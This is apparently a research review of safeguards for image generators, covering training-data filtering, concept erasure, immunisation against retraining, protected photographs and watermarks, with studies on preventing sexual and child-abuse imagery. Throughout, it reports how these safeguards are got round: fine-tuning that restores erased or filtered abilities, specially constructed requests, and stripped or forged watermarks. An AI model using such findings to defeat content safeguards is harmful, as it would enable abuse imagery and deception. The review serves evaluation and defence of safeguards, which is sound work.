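Even a filter for technical quality can make a model worse. Before training its generator, MOSI.AI tested an extra filter on pictures from LAION's cleaned collection. The filter checked size, brightness, watermarks and similar properties, and kept 43% of the pictures. According to the *MOSS-Image Technical Report*, a small model trained on those pictures scored 0.12 for drawing legible text, compared with 0.52 for one trained without the extra filter. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the difference is very large.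 MOSI.AI concluded that developers should keep flawed pictures and describe the flaws in the captions. That makes sense for watermarks and blur, but not for abusive pictures, because accurate captions teach the model to produce them.

### What developers disclose today

Filtering is now routine. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, treats web data as useful only after aggressive filtering. Some developers remove far more than OpenAI did in 2022. *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes cutting about 5 billion pictures to 600 million, and *Mage-Flow* (2026) about 10 billion pairs to 1.3 billion. These reductions show little about safety, because they include duplicates and poor-quality files as well as sexual content or other unwanted pictures.

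Removing duplicates has become standard as well. The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a process that first looks for identical files and then uses a neural network to find pictures that merely look alike. The process also still uses LAION's aesthetic scores. Google's *Imagen 3* team removes duplicates and gives similar pictures less weight in training. Even so, *MONET* (2026), which presents an open collection of training pictures, describes duplicates as an often neglected problem.

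Developers write much less about how they remove harmful pictures. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes seven stages of filtering but gives the NSFW filter one sentence, which lists sexual, violent and other offensive content. *Z-Image* (2025) mentions a model that gives each picture an NSFW score. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) also covers safety in one sentence, which reports that a ready-made NSFW classifier removes potentially inappropriate pictures. Such classifiers behave so differently from one another that readers learn little from this about what was in the model's training data.

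OpenAI now discloses far less about its filtering than it did in 2022. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, covers the training data and its filtering in four sentences. They mention safety classifiers and the reduction of personal information, but omit definitions, thresholds, error rates and the amount of data removed. The same document has detailed tables on how often the finished product lets forbidden pictures through, so OpenAI evidently doesn't object to publishing safety figures in general. Its *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for the next version, ChatGPT Images 2.6.

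Stability AI has also become less open about its training data. It named LAION as the source of its early models' data, but for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, released in 2024, it mentioned only synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data". Taylor and colleagues suggest this may be because of the scrutiny LAION and AI developers have faced. Outsiders could find the abuse images and slurs in LAION's collection because LAION had published it, and developers that keep their data secret avoid such discoveries.

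A developer could disclose much more about its filters without publishing any images. It could state how it defines each category and what share of the data each filter removed. It could also have people label a random sample, then report each filter's detection rate and its false positive rates for women and men. Rare categories would need a very large sample, and only organisations with legal permission could check for CSAM. But for ordinary nudity and violence, OpenAI's labellers were already doing most of this work in 2022.

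## How far filtering removes a capability

Two studies seem to disagree about how well filtering works. Creţu and colleagues removed most pictures of children from the data they used to train generators, and found that within about a dozen attempts a user could still get the kind of picture the filter was meant to prevent. Kamachee and colleagues counted the sexual variants of Stable Diffusion that people had made, and found that the version trained on filtered data had about 1/200 as many as the version before it.

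Both findings can be true because Creţu and colleagues measured what a determined person can get out of a filtered model, while Kamachee and colleagues measured what many people bothered to do with one. The filters also differed, with Creţu and colleagues removing pictures of children and Stability AI removing adult sexual pictures.

### Why the experiment removed children

Removing only CSAM from the training data is not enough, because a model can combine concepts it learned from separate images. The developer also has to remove either all images of children or all sexual content. Creţu and colleagues chose to remove images of children, mainly because "a person under 18" is a clearer category than "sexually explicit conduct". They also counted drawings, sculptures and partial views of a child's body as images of children.

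The child-safety group Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human had already recommended keeping children out of training sets that contain adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. Nobody had tested whether such filtering would stop a generator from producing CSAM.

A direct test would be illegal and unethical, so Creţu and colleagues used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. The filter removes the children and leaves the adults with glasses, just as a real filter for children would leave the adult sexual content. The filter has failed if the model can still draw a child with glasses.

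### Finding the children

Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 ways of detecting children on about 10,000 captioned web pictures of people. The methods included programs that estimate age from a face, searches for words in captions, and AI models that answer questions about a picture. The best method that used only captions found 59% of the pictures with children, and the best that used only the pictures found 88%. A combination of both found 93.9%, the highest rate in the study. Other researchers had reported 99%, but only for pictures whose captions contained words such as "children" or "family", which are easier to find.

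A detector that misses 6% of its targets leaves many of them in a large collection. About 7% of the pictures in one of the study's training sets show a child. At that rate, a collection of two billion pictures would have 140 million that show a child, and the best detector would miss about 8.5 million of them.

*How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) estimated that generators start to imitate a particular face or art style after seeing 200 to 600 pictures of it. To leave only 600 of 140 million pictures, a detector could miss no more than about four in a million. The comparison is rough, since "children" is a much broader category than one person's face, but no existing detector has a miss rate close to that low.

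The best detector also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures of people that showed no child. When Creţu and colleagues used it to filter their training data, it removed about 27% of the pictures, and by their estimates roughly three quarters of those showed no child.

Filtering is also expensive. Filtering a set of 34 million pictures took eight graphics processors nine days. Two billion pictures would take about 100,000 processor-hours, or $200,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A large company can easily pay that, but it is about a hundred times what the cheapest generators cost to train.

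### How many attempts it takes

Creţu and colleagues then trained generators from scratch, using the design of Stable Diffusion 1. They used two collections of web pictures, one of 2.3 million with carefully edited captions and one of 34 million with faces. For each collection, they trained one model on all the pictures and another on those left after filtering, keeping the rest of the training the same. Paid raters said how confident they were that each generated picture showed a child wearing glasses.

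The researchers expressed the difficulty as a number of attempts. If a share r of all attempts succeeds, the chance that n attempts in a row all fail is (1 − r)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − r)^n

and the measure is the smallest n for which this reaches 0.95. In other words, it is the number of attempts after which a user is 95% certain to have at least one picture of the unwanted kind.

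The filtered models needed between 7 and 12 attempts, depending on the training set and the effort put into the requests. If 12 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, then (1 − r)^12 = 0.05, and the success rate per attempt, r, is about 22%. At that rate, a user has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding by the third attempt. The unfiltered models needed only a few fewer attempts.

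Creţu and colleagues want this number to be very large for a hosted model. To raise it to 1,000, a filter would have to cut the success rate from 22% to about 0.3%. Even that might not deter someone who can generate a picture every few seconds and is prepared to wait.

Filtering made the children in the pictures look older. Raters put their average age at about seven and a half in pictures from the unfiltered models and about fifteen in those from the filtered ones. A filtered model may therefore be less useful to some offenders, but it would not be safe, because the legal definition of CSAM covers everyone under 18.

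The models trained on the larger collection needed fewer attempts, 7 to 9 compared with 9 to 12. Creţu and colleagues take this as a sign that filtering would work even less well for commercial generators, which train on billions of pictures. They may be right, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the detector also did worse on the larger collection, where it found only 87% of the children. They estimate that after filtering, children still appeared in about 2% of the pictures in the larger collection, compared with 0.6% in the smaller one. That difference alone could explain why the models trained on the larger collection needed fewer attempts.

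The choice of glasses as a stand-in is a bigger uncertainty. Glasses are small, common and easy to draw, while CSAM is more complex, so a model that manages one combination may fail at the other. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge this, and nobody can lawfully test it. They also didn't test removing both children and sexual content, which would leave a generator without either of the things it needs to combine.

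### Fine-tuning, and a filter that misses nothing

Brief fine-tuning restored nearly all of the lost ability. The filtered model then needed no more attempts than the unfiltered one on the larger collection, and one more on the smaller collection. The children still looked older, but only by about three years. Creţu and colleagues also fine-tuned models to depict particular children and found no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered models, although this part of the study covered only three children and relied on five raters from the team.

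A better detector would not necessarily solve the problem. To see what a perfect filter could achieve, Creţu and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a character it could not have seen in training. They chose Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character from a game released after the model, in November 2022. The model couldn't draw the character, even from a detailed description. After fine-tuning, 87 of 100 pictures showed Sprigatito wearing glasses. The name contains the Spanish word for "kitten", which might have helped, so they repeated the test with the letters scrambled and got 85 of 100.

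This is encouraging for hosted models, because a perfect filter did stop people who could only type requests, but discouraging for open weights. However, a cartoon cat is easy to add to a model that has seen many cats and cartoons. A whole category might be harder to put back if the developer had also removed everything that resembles it.

Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives open-weight models no protection. That is accurate for people willing to fine-tune the model or download a version someone else has fine-tuned, but too strong for people who would only use it unmodified, since filtering is the same modest obstacle to them as to users of a hosted model.

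### What else the model forgot

The filter also made the models worse at some harmless subjects. The model trained on the filtered version of the larger collection was less likely to produce a recognisable playground when asked for one. This didn't happen with the smaller collection, probably because more than half of its pictures contain no people, so many pictures of empty playgrounds remained after filtering. Every picture in the larger collection contains a face, and the faces in playground pictures usually belong to children.

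Mothers looked older in pictures from both filtered models. With the larger collection, the filtered model also showed women as paintings or in other stylised forms more often than the unfiltered model did. Creţu and colleagues then tried detectors that wrongly flagged fewer pictures. This removed two of the side effects with the larger collection but created new side effects with the smaller collection, including a shortage of playgrounds.

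A standard score for overall picture quality barely reflected these losses. The score averages over thousands of requests, so a model can get much worse at drawing playgrounds without lowering it much. A developer that filters out a category should therefore also test how well the model draws the things that usually appear alongside it.

### Removing unsafe pictures in general

*No Safe Dose* tested a broader filter, which covered violence, hate, weapons and self-harm as well as nudity and sexual content. The researchers trained the same generator several times, changing only the share of unsafe pictures in its training data. Each model then produced 10,000 pictures, 90% of them in response to requests chosen to provoke unsafe content.

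| Unsafe pictures in the training data | Unsafe pictures among the results |
|---|---|
| 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 1.2% (the collection as the researchers found it) | 20.6% |
| None, according to one classifier | 16.6% |
| None, according to any of four classifiers | 13.6% |

Removing every training picture that the first classifier flagged cut unsafe output by about a fifth, and using four classifiers cut it by about a third. The researchers attribute the remaining unsafe output to composition, meaning that the model combines concepts it learned from safe pictures into unsafe ones. Missed pictures can't explain it, because the other classifiers found very few unsafe pictures in the filtered data.

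About 1% of the pictures generated from ordinary requests counted as unsafe, whatever the training data contained. A developer that tests its model only with such requests would therefore see little benefit from filtering.

Filtering reduced nudity and sexual content more than any other category, while hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship with the training data. This may be because a model needs training images of naked bodies to generate them, whereas a picture can be hateful because of how it combines ordinary things. The result is mildly encouraging for developers whose main worry is non-consensual intimate imagery.

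How often a model produced unsafe pictures depended on their share of the training collection, not their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe pictures, 26.2% of the output was unsafe when the collection held one million pictures, but only 20.6% when it held eight million. The 8.5 million pictures of children that a detector would miss in a collection of two billion are therefore less alarming than their number suggests, since they make up less than half a percent of the total. However, one filtered model in Creţu and colleagues' experiment still drew children after training on a collection in which only about 0.6% of the pictures showed any.

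When the researchers also replaced the usual text encoder with one trained to ignore unsafe meanings, the filtered model's unsafe output fell from 16.6% to 9.6%. A developer has to choose the encoder early, because the image network learns to work with one particular encoder.

The benefit of filtering also shrank without any attempt at misuse. After the researchers fine-tuned the cleanest of the main models on attractive pictures that all four classifiers labeled safe, its unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. This may be because the model had become better at drawing realistic pictures of every kind. It was still safer than models trained on dirtier data and fine-tuned the same way, but by a smaller margin than before.

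These figures come from models trained mostly on AI-generated pictures. A model trained on filtered photographs from the web produced a higher share of unsafe pictures, 23.1%. The researchers found no loss of quality from filtering, but they relied on average scores like the one that had failed to reveal the missing playgrounds.

### The record of Stable Diffusion

The history of Stable Diffusion is the best evidence of how people behave once a model is public, which experiments can't show. Stability AI trained the first version in 2022 on web pictures with little filtering. For version 2, released in November 2022, it used LAION's automatic scores to remove adult content. In July 2023 it released a larger model, SDXL, without saying whether it had filtered the data.

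Kamachee and colleagues searched a large distribution platform for variants of each version, meaning copies that users had fine-tuned and shared. The platform labels sexual variants. The last column below is the number of sexual variants divided by the ratio.

| Version | Filter for sexual pictures | Sexual variants | Sexual variants per other variant | Other variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weak | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 75,700 |
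| 2 | Yes | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 |
| SDXL | Undisclosed | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 27,600 |

The number of sexual variants fell by a factor of about 199 between versions 1 and 2, which Kamachee and colleagues call a success story for data filtering. The number of other variants also fell, by a factor of about 81, as people largely stopped making variants of any kind. The ratio of sexual to other variants fell from 0.49 to 0.20, so only a factor of about 2.5 reflects a lower sexual share (81 × 2.45 ≈ 199).

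If version 2 had been just as unpopular but had kept version 1's ratio, it would have had about 456 sexual variants instead of 186. The difference of 270 is tiny compared with version 1's 37,000 variants.

The filter may still account for much of the fall, since it may have helped make the model unpopular. In forum posts that Kamachee and colleagues collected, one user called version 2 poor for celebrities, artists and sexual content, and another said people had abandoned it because it couldn't produce any sexual content. If that is why they left, the filter caused much of the fall. It also drove away people who made harmless variants, which hurt them and gives a developer a strong reason not to filter so strictly again.

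However, version 2 also worked at a higher resolution than version 1 and had a different text encoder. The new encoder could well explain why the model was worse at celebrities and artists' styles, which a filter for adult pictures doesn't target directly. Version 1 also came out three months earlier, and people had already made tools and variants for it. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that design changes and users' preferences may have contributed, and counts from one platform can't separate these causes.

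SDXL is hard to use as evidence because no one outside Stability AI knows how it was made. It has the highest ratio of sexual variants of all, and Kamachee and colleagues infer that Stability AI gave in to the complaints and went back to training on sexual pictures. But Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, found signs of the opposite. They gave three versions the same 1,334 requests likely to produce something unsafe, most of them written by users. An automatic filter flagged 20.9% of the pictures from version 1.5, 14.4% from version 2.1 and 11.3% from SDXL. Wu and colleagues suspect that Stability AI had filtered SDXL's data as well.

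If Kamachee and colleagues are right, sexual use followed the filtering across all three versions, falling when Stability AI filtered the data and returning when it stopped. If Wu and colleagues are right, SDXL shows that a filtered model can still become a favourite for sexual pictures once it is good enough for people to bother fine-tuning it. That would support Creţu and colleagues and mean that version 2 escaped misuse largely because few people wanted to use it at all.

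Wu and colleagues' figures also better indicate what filtering did to version 2 itself. Flagged output fell by about a third from version 1.5, which is close to the effect in *No Safe Dose* and far below a factor of 199. Version 2.1 still drew nude women for some requests that mentioned only an artistic style.

A model can still produce sexual content after its developer reports filtering that content from the training data. Kamachee and colleagues describe an open-weight video generator whose developer reported scoring and filtering all its training data for sexual content. In their counts, people used this model more than any other to make sexual videos. The developer didn't publish how strict the filter was, so outsiders can't tell whether it was too weak or whether fine-tuning restored the capability.

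### A generator that never saw people

OpenAI tried a much more drastic filter. *GLIDE* (2021) describes how the company collected several hundred million pictures from the internet, removed those containing people along with some violent pictures and hate symbols, and trained a small generator on the rest for release. OpenAI's testers then tried to make the generator draw people but never got a recognisable human.

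Removing people from the training data is the clearest success for filtering in an image generator. It removes both parts of the definition of CSAM at once and leaves few related pictures from which the model could piece together a person. But it also makes the model useless for most of what customers want. Creţu and colleagues point out that such a generator is far less general than any available commercial or open model.

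Even this filter had gaps. When OpenAI combined the generator with a public version of the scoring network CLIP, which had learned from unfiltered data, the pair produced some recognisable facial expressions and hateful pictures. CLIP did about as well with another public generator, so OpenAI's release added little to what people could already do, but a developer can't control what others combine with its model. The generator could also still edit existing pictures, so someone could alter a photograph of a real person without needing the model to generate a person.

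OpenAI didn't report trying to fine-tune the model to restore its ability to draw people. Its test supports the claim that the model couldn't draw people without fine-tuning, but doesn't show how long that would last once others had the weights.

### Why filtering held up better in language models

Filtering has resisted fine-tuning best in language models. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on data from which they had removed documents about potentially dangerous biology. Their stricter filter removed 8 to 9% of the documents. Compared with models trained on unfiltered data, the filtered models did much worse on questions about that biology and about as well on other subjects. Their scores on those biology questions stayed low through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of the missing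 material. Safeguards that developers add after training had withstood at most a tenth as much fine-tuning.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) summarizes two more recent studies with similar results. Undoing a filter took orders of magnitude more computation than undoing other safeguards, and in one of the studies filtering reduced the unwanted knowledge more in larger models. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge while a language model was training on filtered text. Restoring that knowledge then took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as with filtering alone.

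Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured doesn't come from the missing information, and that filtering may add little or no resistance.

Even if the resistance is real, there are several reasons to doubt that image generators would share it. One is that suitable training material is easier to find for images. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps takes little computing, and expect that finding good documents to train on would be harder. The biology documents they used are part of a collection of datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make. An image filter, by contrast, mostly removes ordinary pictures, which are plentiful.

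Another reason is the kind of ability involved. A model can't work out a fact about a virus from unrelated documents, but the look of a person is less specific, and an image generator can assemble much of it from related pictures. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction between precise knowledge and general tendencies such as rudeness. When they tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic content, the filtering had not consistently made the models harder to fine-tune for misuse. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) also suggest that filtering may be better at preventing complex harmful abilities than simple ones.

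The studies also judge success differently. O'Brien and colleagues used questions with four possible answers, so a model that knows nothing still gets about 25% right. In Creţu and colleagues' experiment, a success rate of 22% counts as a failure of the filter. Both standards are reasonable, because someone who gets four answers about a virus can't easily tell which is correct, while someone who generates four pictures can see at once which one came out as intended. An image filter therefore has to push the success rate much lower to be useful against a patient user.

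Filtering limits what a model can produce on its own, but not what it can do with material the user supplies. This is true of both text and images. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use dangerous information when a user included it with the question, and OpenAI's image generator could still edit a photograph of a person.

Creţu and colleagues trained models that were small by commercial standards, and nobody has yet run a comparable fine-tuning test on a large image generator. A more thorough filter in a larger model could last longer than theirs did.

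### What a developer can claim

A developer that filters its training data can fairly say that misuse now takes more work. The evidence includes the extra attempts needed in Creţu and colleagues' experiment, the lower rates of unsafe output in *No Safe Dose*, and the smaller share of Stable Diffusion 2 variants that are sexual. Some casual offenders will therefore give up. But the Stable Diffusion counts don't justify telling the public that a filter will reduce misuse by a factor of 200.

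Claiming that a model cannot produce a forbidden picture requires much stronger evidence. OpenAI came closest to supporting that claim, by filtering out images of people altogether. For a filter that removes only children or only sexual content, Creţu and colleagues' results count against the claim if even a few percent of the targeted images remain in the training data. If the model's weights are open, the results count against it even if none of those images remain.

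The distinction matters because the European ban requires reliable safeguards. A model that produced forbidden output in a fifth of attempts would plainly not meet that requirement. Filtering can be part of a developer's defence, but it is unlikely to be enough by itself.

Filtering is more useful on a hosted model, because each extra attempt a user needs gives the service another chance to detect misuse. Someone who has downloaded the weights can make every attempt unobserved. Suppose a hosted service's checks catch 30% of attempts at misuse. Someone who needs three attempts then has a 66% chance of being caught, and someone who needs twelve has a 99% chance. The real gain would be smaller, because offenders can spread their attempts over several accounts, as Creţu and colleagues warn.

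## Changing the model: erased concepts, resistance to retraining and marked outputs

A developer that discovers a harmful ability in a finished model may not want to filter the data and train again from scratch. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that training Stable Diffusion 2 on filtered pictures took 150,000 processor-hours. The paper proposes a method of concept erasure, which changes a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of picture. The method needs far less computation, at 1,000 short training steps, and requires no pictures, only a word for what the developer wants to remove.

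### How concept erasure works

The developer makes two copies of the model, freezes one and trains the other. In each step, the copy in training partly generates a picture for the unwanted word, such as "nudity". The frozen copy then estimates the noise in that picture twice, once with the word and once without it. Training moves the other copy's estimate towards a combination of the two:

ε_θ(x_t, c, t) ← ε_θ*(x_t, t) − η · [ε_θ*(x_t, c, t) − ε_θ*(x_t, t)]

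Here x_t is the unfinished picture at noise level t, and c is the unwanted word. The left side is the noise estimate from the copy in training, with weights θ, when it is given the word. The first term on the right is the estimate from the frozen copy, with weights θ*, when it is given no text. The square brackets contain the difference the word makes to the frozen copy's estimate. Subtracting this difference steers the picture away from the concept, and η sets how strongly. If η were 0, the word would have no effect on the picture.

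Imagen uses the same formula, with w in place of −η, to make pictures follow a request more closely. It applies the formula each time it generates a picture, whereas erasure builds the result into the model's weights. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes the training goal as the average squared difference between the two sides of the equation.

The developer also chooses which weights to change. Cross-attention layers let the user's prompt influence the image. Changing only these layers removes an artist's style when a prompt names the artist, and mostly leaves similar styles alone. Nudity can appear even when the prompt doesn't ask for it, so Gandikota and colleagues removed it by changing the other layers, which affect the image whatever the prompt says.

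One test compared three versions of Stable Diffusion on 4,703 requests from a collection meant to provoke inappropriate pictures. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from the original, 417 from the version trained on filtered data and 134 from the version with nudity erased. Many of the requests don't mention nudity, so the test is better evidence of how often nudity appears by accident than of what a determined user could get.

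Erasure also worked well on artists' styles. Thirteen people looked at five real works by an artist and rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that another picture was by the same artist. The artists' own works scored 3.85 on average, the original model's imitations 3.21, and the imitations made after erasure 1.12.

### What erasure does to other pictures

A stronger setting removes more of the unwanted concept but does more damage to the model's other output. Gandikota and colleagues measured this damage by generating images of ten kinds of object with the models and checking how often an image classifier recognised the objects.

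| Strength η | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

The strongest setting leaves 8% of the original amount of nudity, compared with 17% at the weakest, but the loss on objects is almost five times as large. As with filtering, a standard score for overall picture quality doesn't always reflect such damage. At the weakest setting, the score improved slightly despite the loss on objects.

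Some concepts are also harder than others to separate from related concepts. Erasing "French horn" removed almost every French horn, but recognition of the other nine objects fell from 76% to 49%. Erasing "church" tended to remove the crosses and leave the buildings, and the classifier still recognised a church in 54% of the pictures, down from 74%.

Such damage occurs partly because the formula contains nothing to protect other concepts, as *CRCE* (2025) points out. Newer methods cause less damage. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports erasing 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds on one graphics processor, with little harm to the model's pictures of other celebrities. A developer could use this method to make fakes of well-known people harder to request by name. It would not protect private people, because the model cannot produce their faces from their names and the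 user supplies a photograph instead.

Developers also can't assume that an erasure method that works on one generator will work on another. *Steering Fields* (2026) applied an older method to FLUX, a more recent model, and tested it with requests designed to provoke nudity. Nudity was detected in 70.7% of the pictures before erasure and 72.3% after. The paper's own method cut the rate on Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 47% to 29%.

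### Erased concepts can return

*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed techniques like concept erasure. These results contradict an earlier claim by Gandikota and colleagues that users could not circumvent erasure even if they had the weights.

The ability can even return when nobody is trying to restore it. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, used several methods to erase guns from Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned the models on four pictures of a dog. With Gandikota and colleagues' method, the success rate of ordinary requests for a gun rose from 2% to 24%. With another method it rose only from 8% to 10%, but that method had removed less of the ability. Someone who only wants pictures of their own dog may therefore partly undo the erasure without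 noticing.

A likely explanation is that erasure mainly changes how the model responds to the unwanted word, and leaves much of the information about the concept in its inner layers. Li, Xiong and colleagues studied attention heads, small units that determine which parts of the picture and the text influence each other. Fine-tuning barely changes some of these heads. If erasure has altered them, later fine-tuning tends to move them back towards their original behaviour. Their method, SHACE, therefore leaves the 30 most stable heads untouched and makes its changes elsewhere. With SHACE, the success rate for guns rose from 0% to only 6% after training on the dog pictures. The method also remained effective when they extended the fine-tuning from 200 steps to 600.

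The SHACE paper acknowledges that neither SHACE nor comparable methods offer any general guarantee against someone who deliberately retrains a model on the erased concept. For intimate imagery, deliberate retraining is the most important case, because the people who want the ability back will train on the pictures the developer wanted to exclude.

Erasure is more useful on a hosted model that users can't fine-tune, but it still needs other safeguards. In the model that had guns erased with Gandikota and colleagues' method, ordinary requests produced images of guns only 2% of the time, but two sets of specially constructed requests succeeded 20% and 47% of the time, before any fine-tuning.

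### Making a model resist retraining

Some researchers try to make deliberate retraining fail, which they call immunisation. Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, alternate between two kinds of training. On harmless pictures they train the model in the usual way, so that it keeps its quality. On harmful pictures they make the following quantity as small as possible:

L_immunize = L_max + β · L_noise

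L_max is the ordinary training error with a minus sign in front, so reducing it makes the model worse at producing the harmful pictures. L_noise measures how much the signals in the model's inner layers differ from random noise, and reducing it scrambles the information those layers hold about the harmful pictures. The number β sets the weight given to L_noise. The scrambling matters because a model can produce poor pictures of something and still hold the information it needs to relearn it.

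Abdalla and colleagues tested immunisation against sexual content using 40 pictures. They immunised Stable Diffusion 1.5 with half of them, then fine-tuned it on the other half and examined the results after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps. A model with ordinary erasure quickly relearned to generate sexual content. The immunised model produced noise or failed pictures, but it could still learn a harmless subject. An earlier immunisation method, IMMA, also blocked relearning, but it left the model much worse at learning anything else.

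The test on Van Gogh's style shows more clearly how such protection wears off. The model with ordinary erasure had regained the style by step 100 of retraining. The immunised model showed no sign of the style until about step 600, when it began to reproduce the training paintings, but it still couldn't generate a cat in that style when prompted.

Kamachee and colleagues describe the method developed by Abdalla and colleagues as resisting up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content. This is a real advance on earlier erasure, but 2,500 steps is the last point at which Abdalla and colleagues checked. The protection might last longer, or fail sooner against someone with more pictures. At an assumed speed of two steps a second, 2,500 steps would take only about 21 minutes. Abdalla and colleagues don't promise full immunity, and their method handles only one concept at a time.

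*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) presents a method for slowing relearning, but when the researchers retrained Stable Diffusion with a common procedure, the method did no better than earlier ones. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues tested four other immunisation methods and found that protection weakened sharply when an attacker retrained the model differently from the way the developer had simulated.

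CLAMP, which was designed to last for thousands of retraining steps, was probably the best of the methods that Li, Wang and colleagues tried on artists' styles. Under the conditions it was built for, CLAMP made retrained models' pictures 18 to 40% less similar to the work of five artists. Under other conditions, the reduction for one artist fell from 21% to about 1%. In some tests of other methods, the immunised model learned the style better than an unprotected one did. The researchers did not test GIFT, which may avoid part of the problem because it doesn't simulate a particular way of retraining.

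Even if most attempts to retrain an open model failed, the model would be protected only for a while, because one person who succeeded could share the altered copy with everyone else. If 500 people try and each has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%. The value of resistance to retraining therefore depends heavily on whether distribution platforms remove altered copies.

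Resistance to retraining may also help a developer legally. The European ban covers forbidden output that people can get without "significant technical modification". If retraining a model takes long, skilled work, its developer has a better argument that the modification was significant. To support that argument, the developer would need to test the model against many retraining methods, including ones it did not consider when designing the protection.

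### Protecting people's photographs

Developers can use erasure and immunisation to prevent certain kinds of picture, but people can also protect their own photographs. Existing software adds tiny, nearly invisible changes to a photograph before its owner posts it, which makes it harder for image generators to edit the photograph or learn from it. This leaves the work to the potential victims, and someone who controls a model's weights can adapt the model to cope with the changes.

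Kang, Park and Ahn (2026), in *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, want developers to help by training their models to respond to such protected pictures. They propose four requirements for doing this in a model with open weights:

- **Protection effectiveness:** the model must actually fail at the unauthorised edit or imitation. A change in its inner workings is not enough.
- **Clean fidelity:** the model must work as before on pictures without protection.
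- **Compatibility:** the model should recognise the protection tools people already use, so that they don't have to process their old pictures again for each developer.
- **Tamper resistance:** the protection should survive attempts to remove it by changing the weights.

Kang and colleagues focused on tamper resistance. They trained the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, which compresses and decompresses pictures, to turn protected pictures into high-contrast patterns, making faithful edits impossible. They then measured how much edits of protected pictures differed from edits of the same pictures without protection. The trained model scored 0.751, compared with 0.225 for ordinary Stable Diffusion, where the protection tool has some effect by itself. But a single pass of retraining aimed at removing the protection pushed the trained model's score below 0.225.

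To prevent this, they repeatedly simulated such retraining while building in the protection. The model then still scored 0.622 after 20 passes, although a second run scored only 0.495. The fidelity of ordinary pictures fell from 30.9 to 25.7 decibels, which means the squared error roughly tripled. This affects everyone who uses the model, including people who never asked for protection.

Kang and colleagues call their result "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security". They tested it on artworks rather than personal photographs and with only one protection tool, so they have not yet shown compatibility. The protection also assumes that the developer has never released an unprotected version of the model. Even a perfect version would work only in models whose developers take part, and would help only people who treat their photographs before posting them. This excludes a pupil whose picture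 is on the school's website. For now this is a research direction that developers shouldn't count as a safeguard.

### Watermarks and signed origin data

A developer can also leave the model's abilities alone and mark the images it produces. An invisible watermark is a pattern in the picture that people can't see but a detector can read. The generator usually spreads the pattern across the whole picture, so a cropped version still contains part of it.

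The detector can accept an imperfect match. Suppose the pattern encodes 48 bits, each 0 or 1. An unmarked picture would match about half of them by chance, and the probability that it matches 41 or more is about 1 in 3 million. The detector can therefore recognise a marked picture even if cropping or compression has flipped seven of the bits. Heavier changes can destroy the pattern.

With signed origin data, the program that makes the picture attaches a record of how and when it did so, together with a numerical fingerprint of the file. It signs both with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. The signature is much harder to forge than a watermark. Cropping changes the fingerprint, so the check fails unless the editing program records the crop and signs the new version. The signature is also much easier to lose than a watermark, because screenshots don't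 carry it and many websites strip such data from uploaded pictures.

Bengio and colleagues warn that people can remove, forge or degrade these marks with fairly simple processing, and that developers use them inconsistently. A forged watermark can make a genuine photograph look generated, which could help a politician dismiss an embarrassing picture. A picture without a mark isn't necessarily real, since it may come from a generator that doesn't add one.

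A hosted service can mark every picture before the user receives it. With open weights, users can switch off a marking program that runs after the generator as easily as they can a separate safety filter. The developer can instead train the model to produce marked pictures, and Kang and colleagues cite a watermark meant to survive fine-tuning. As with immunisation, whether such a mark lasts depends on how well it withstands retraining.

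Marks help most against deception, because a fake picture of a bombed street does its damage when people believe it. If a news site or social network reads the mark and tells its users, it can prevent much of that damage. But a fake nude can humiliate someone even when everybody knows it is fake, and abuse material is illegal with or without a mark. In such cases, marks can still help afterwards by showing which generator made a picture or helping investigators work out whether a real child needs rescuing. Kamachee and colleagues therefore treat marks as a way to understand misuse rather than reduce it directly.

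### The European marking duty

In the European Union, Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The marks must be reliable, hard to destroy and readable by other companies' tools, but only as far as current technology allows, taking into account cost and the type of content. A developer therefore doesn't break the law merely because somebody removes a watermark, but a mark that disappears when the image is resized would be hard to defend if better ones were available.

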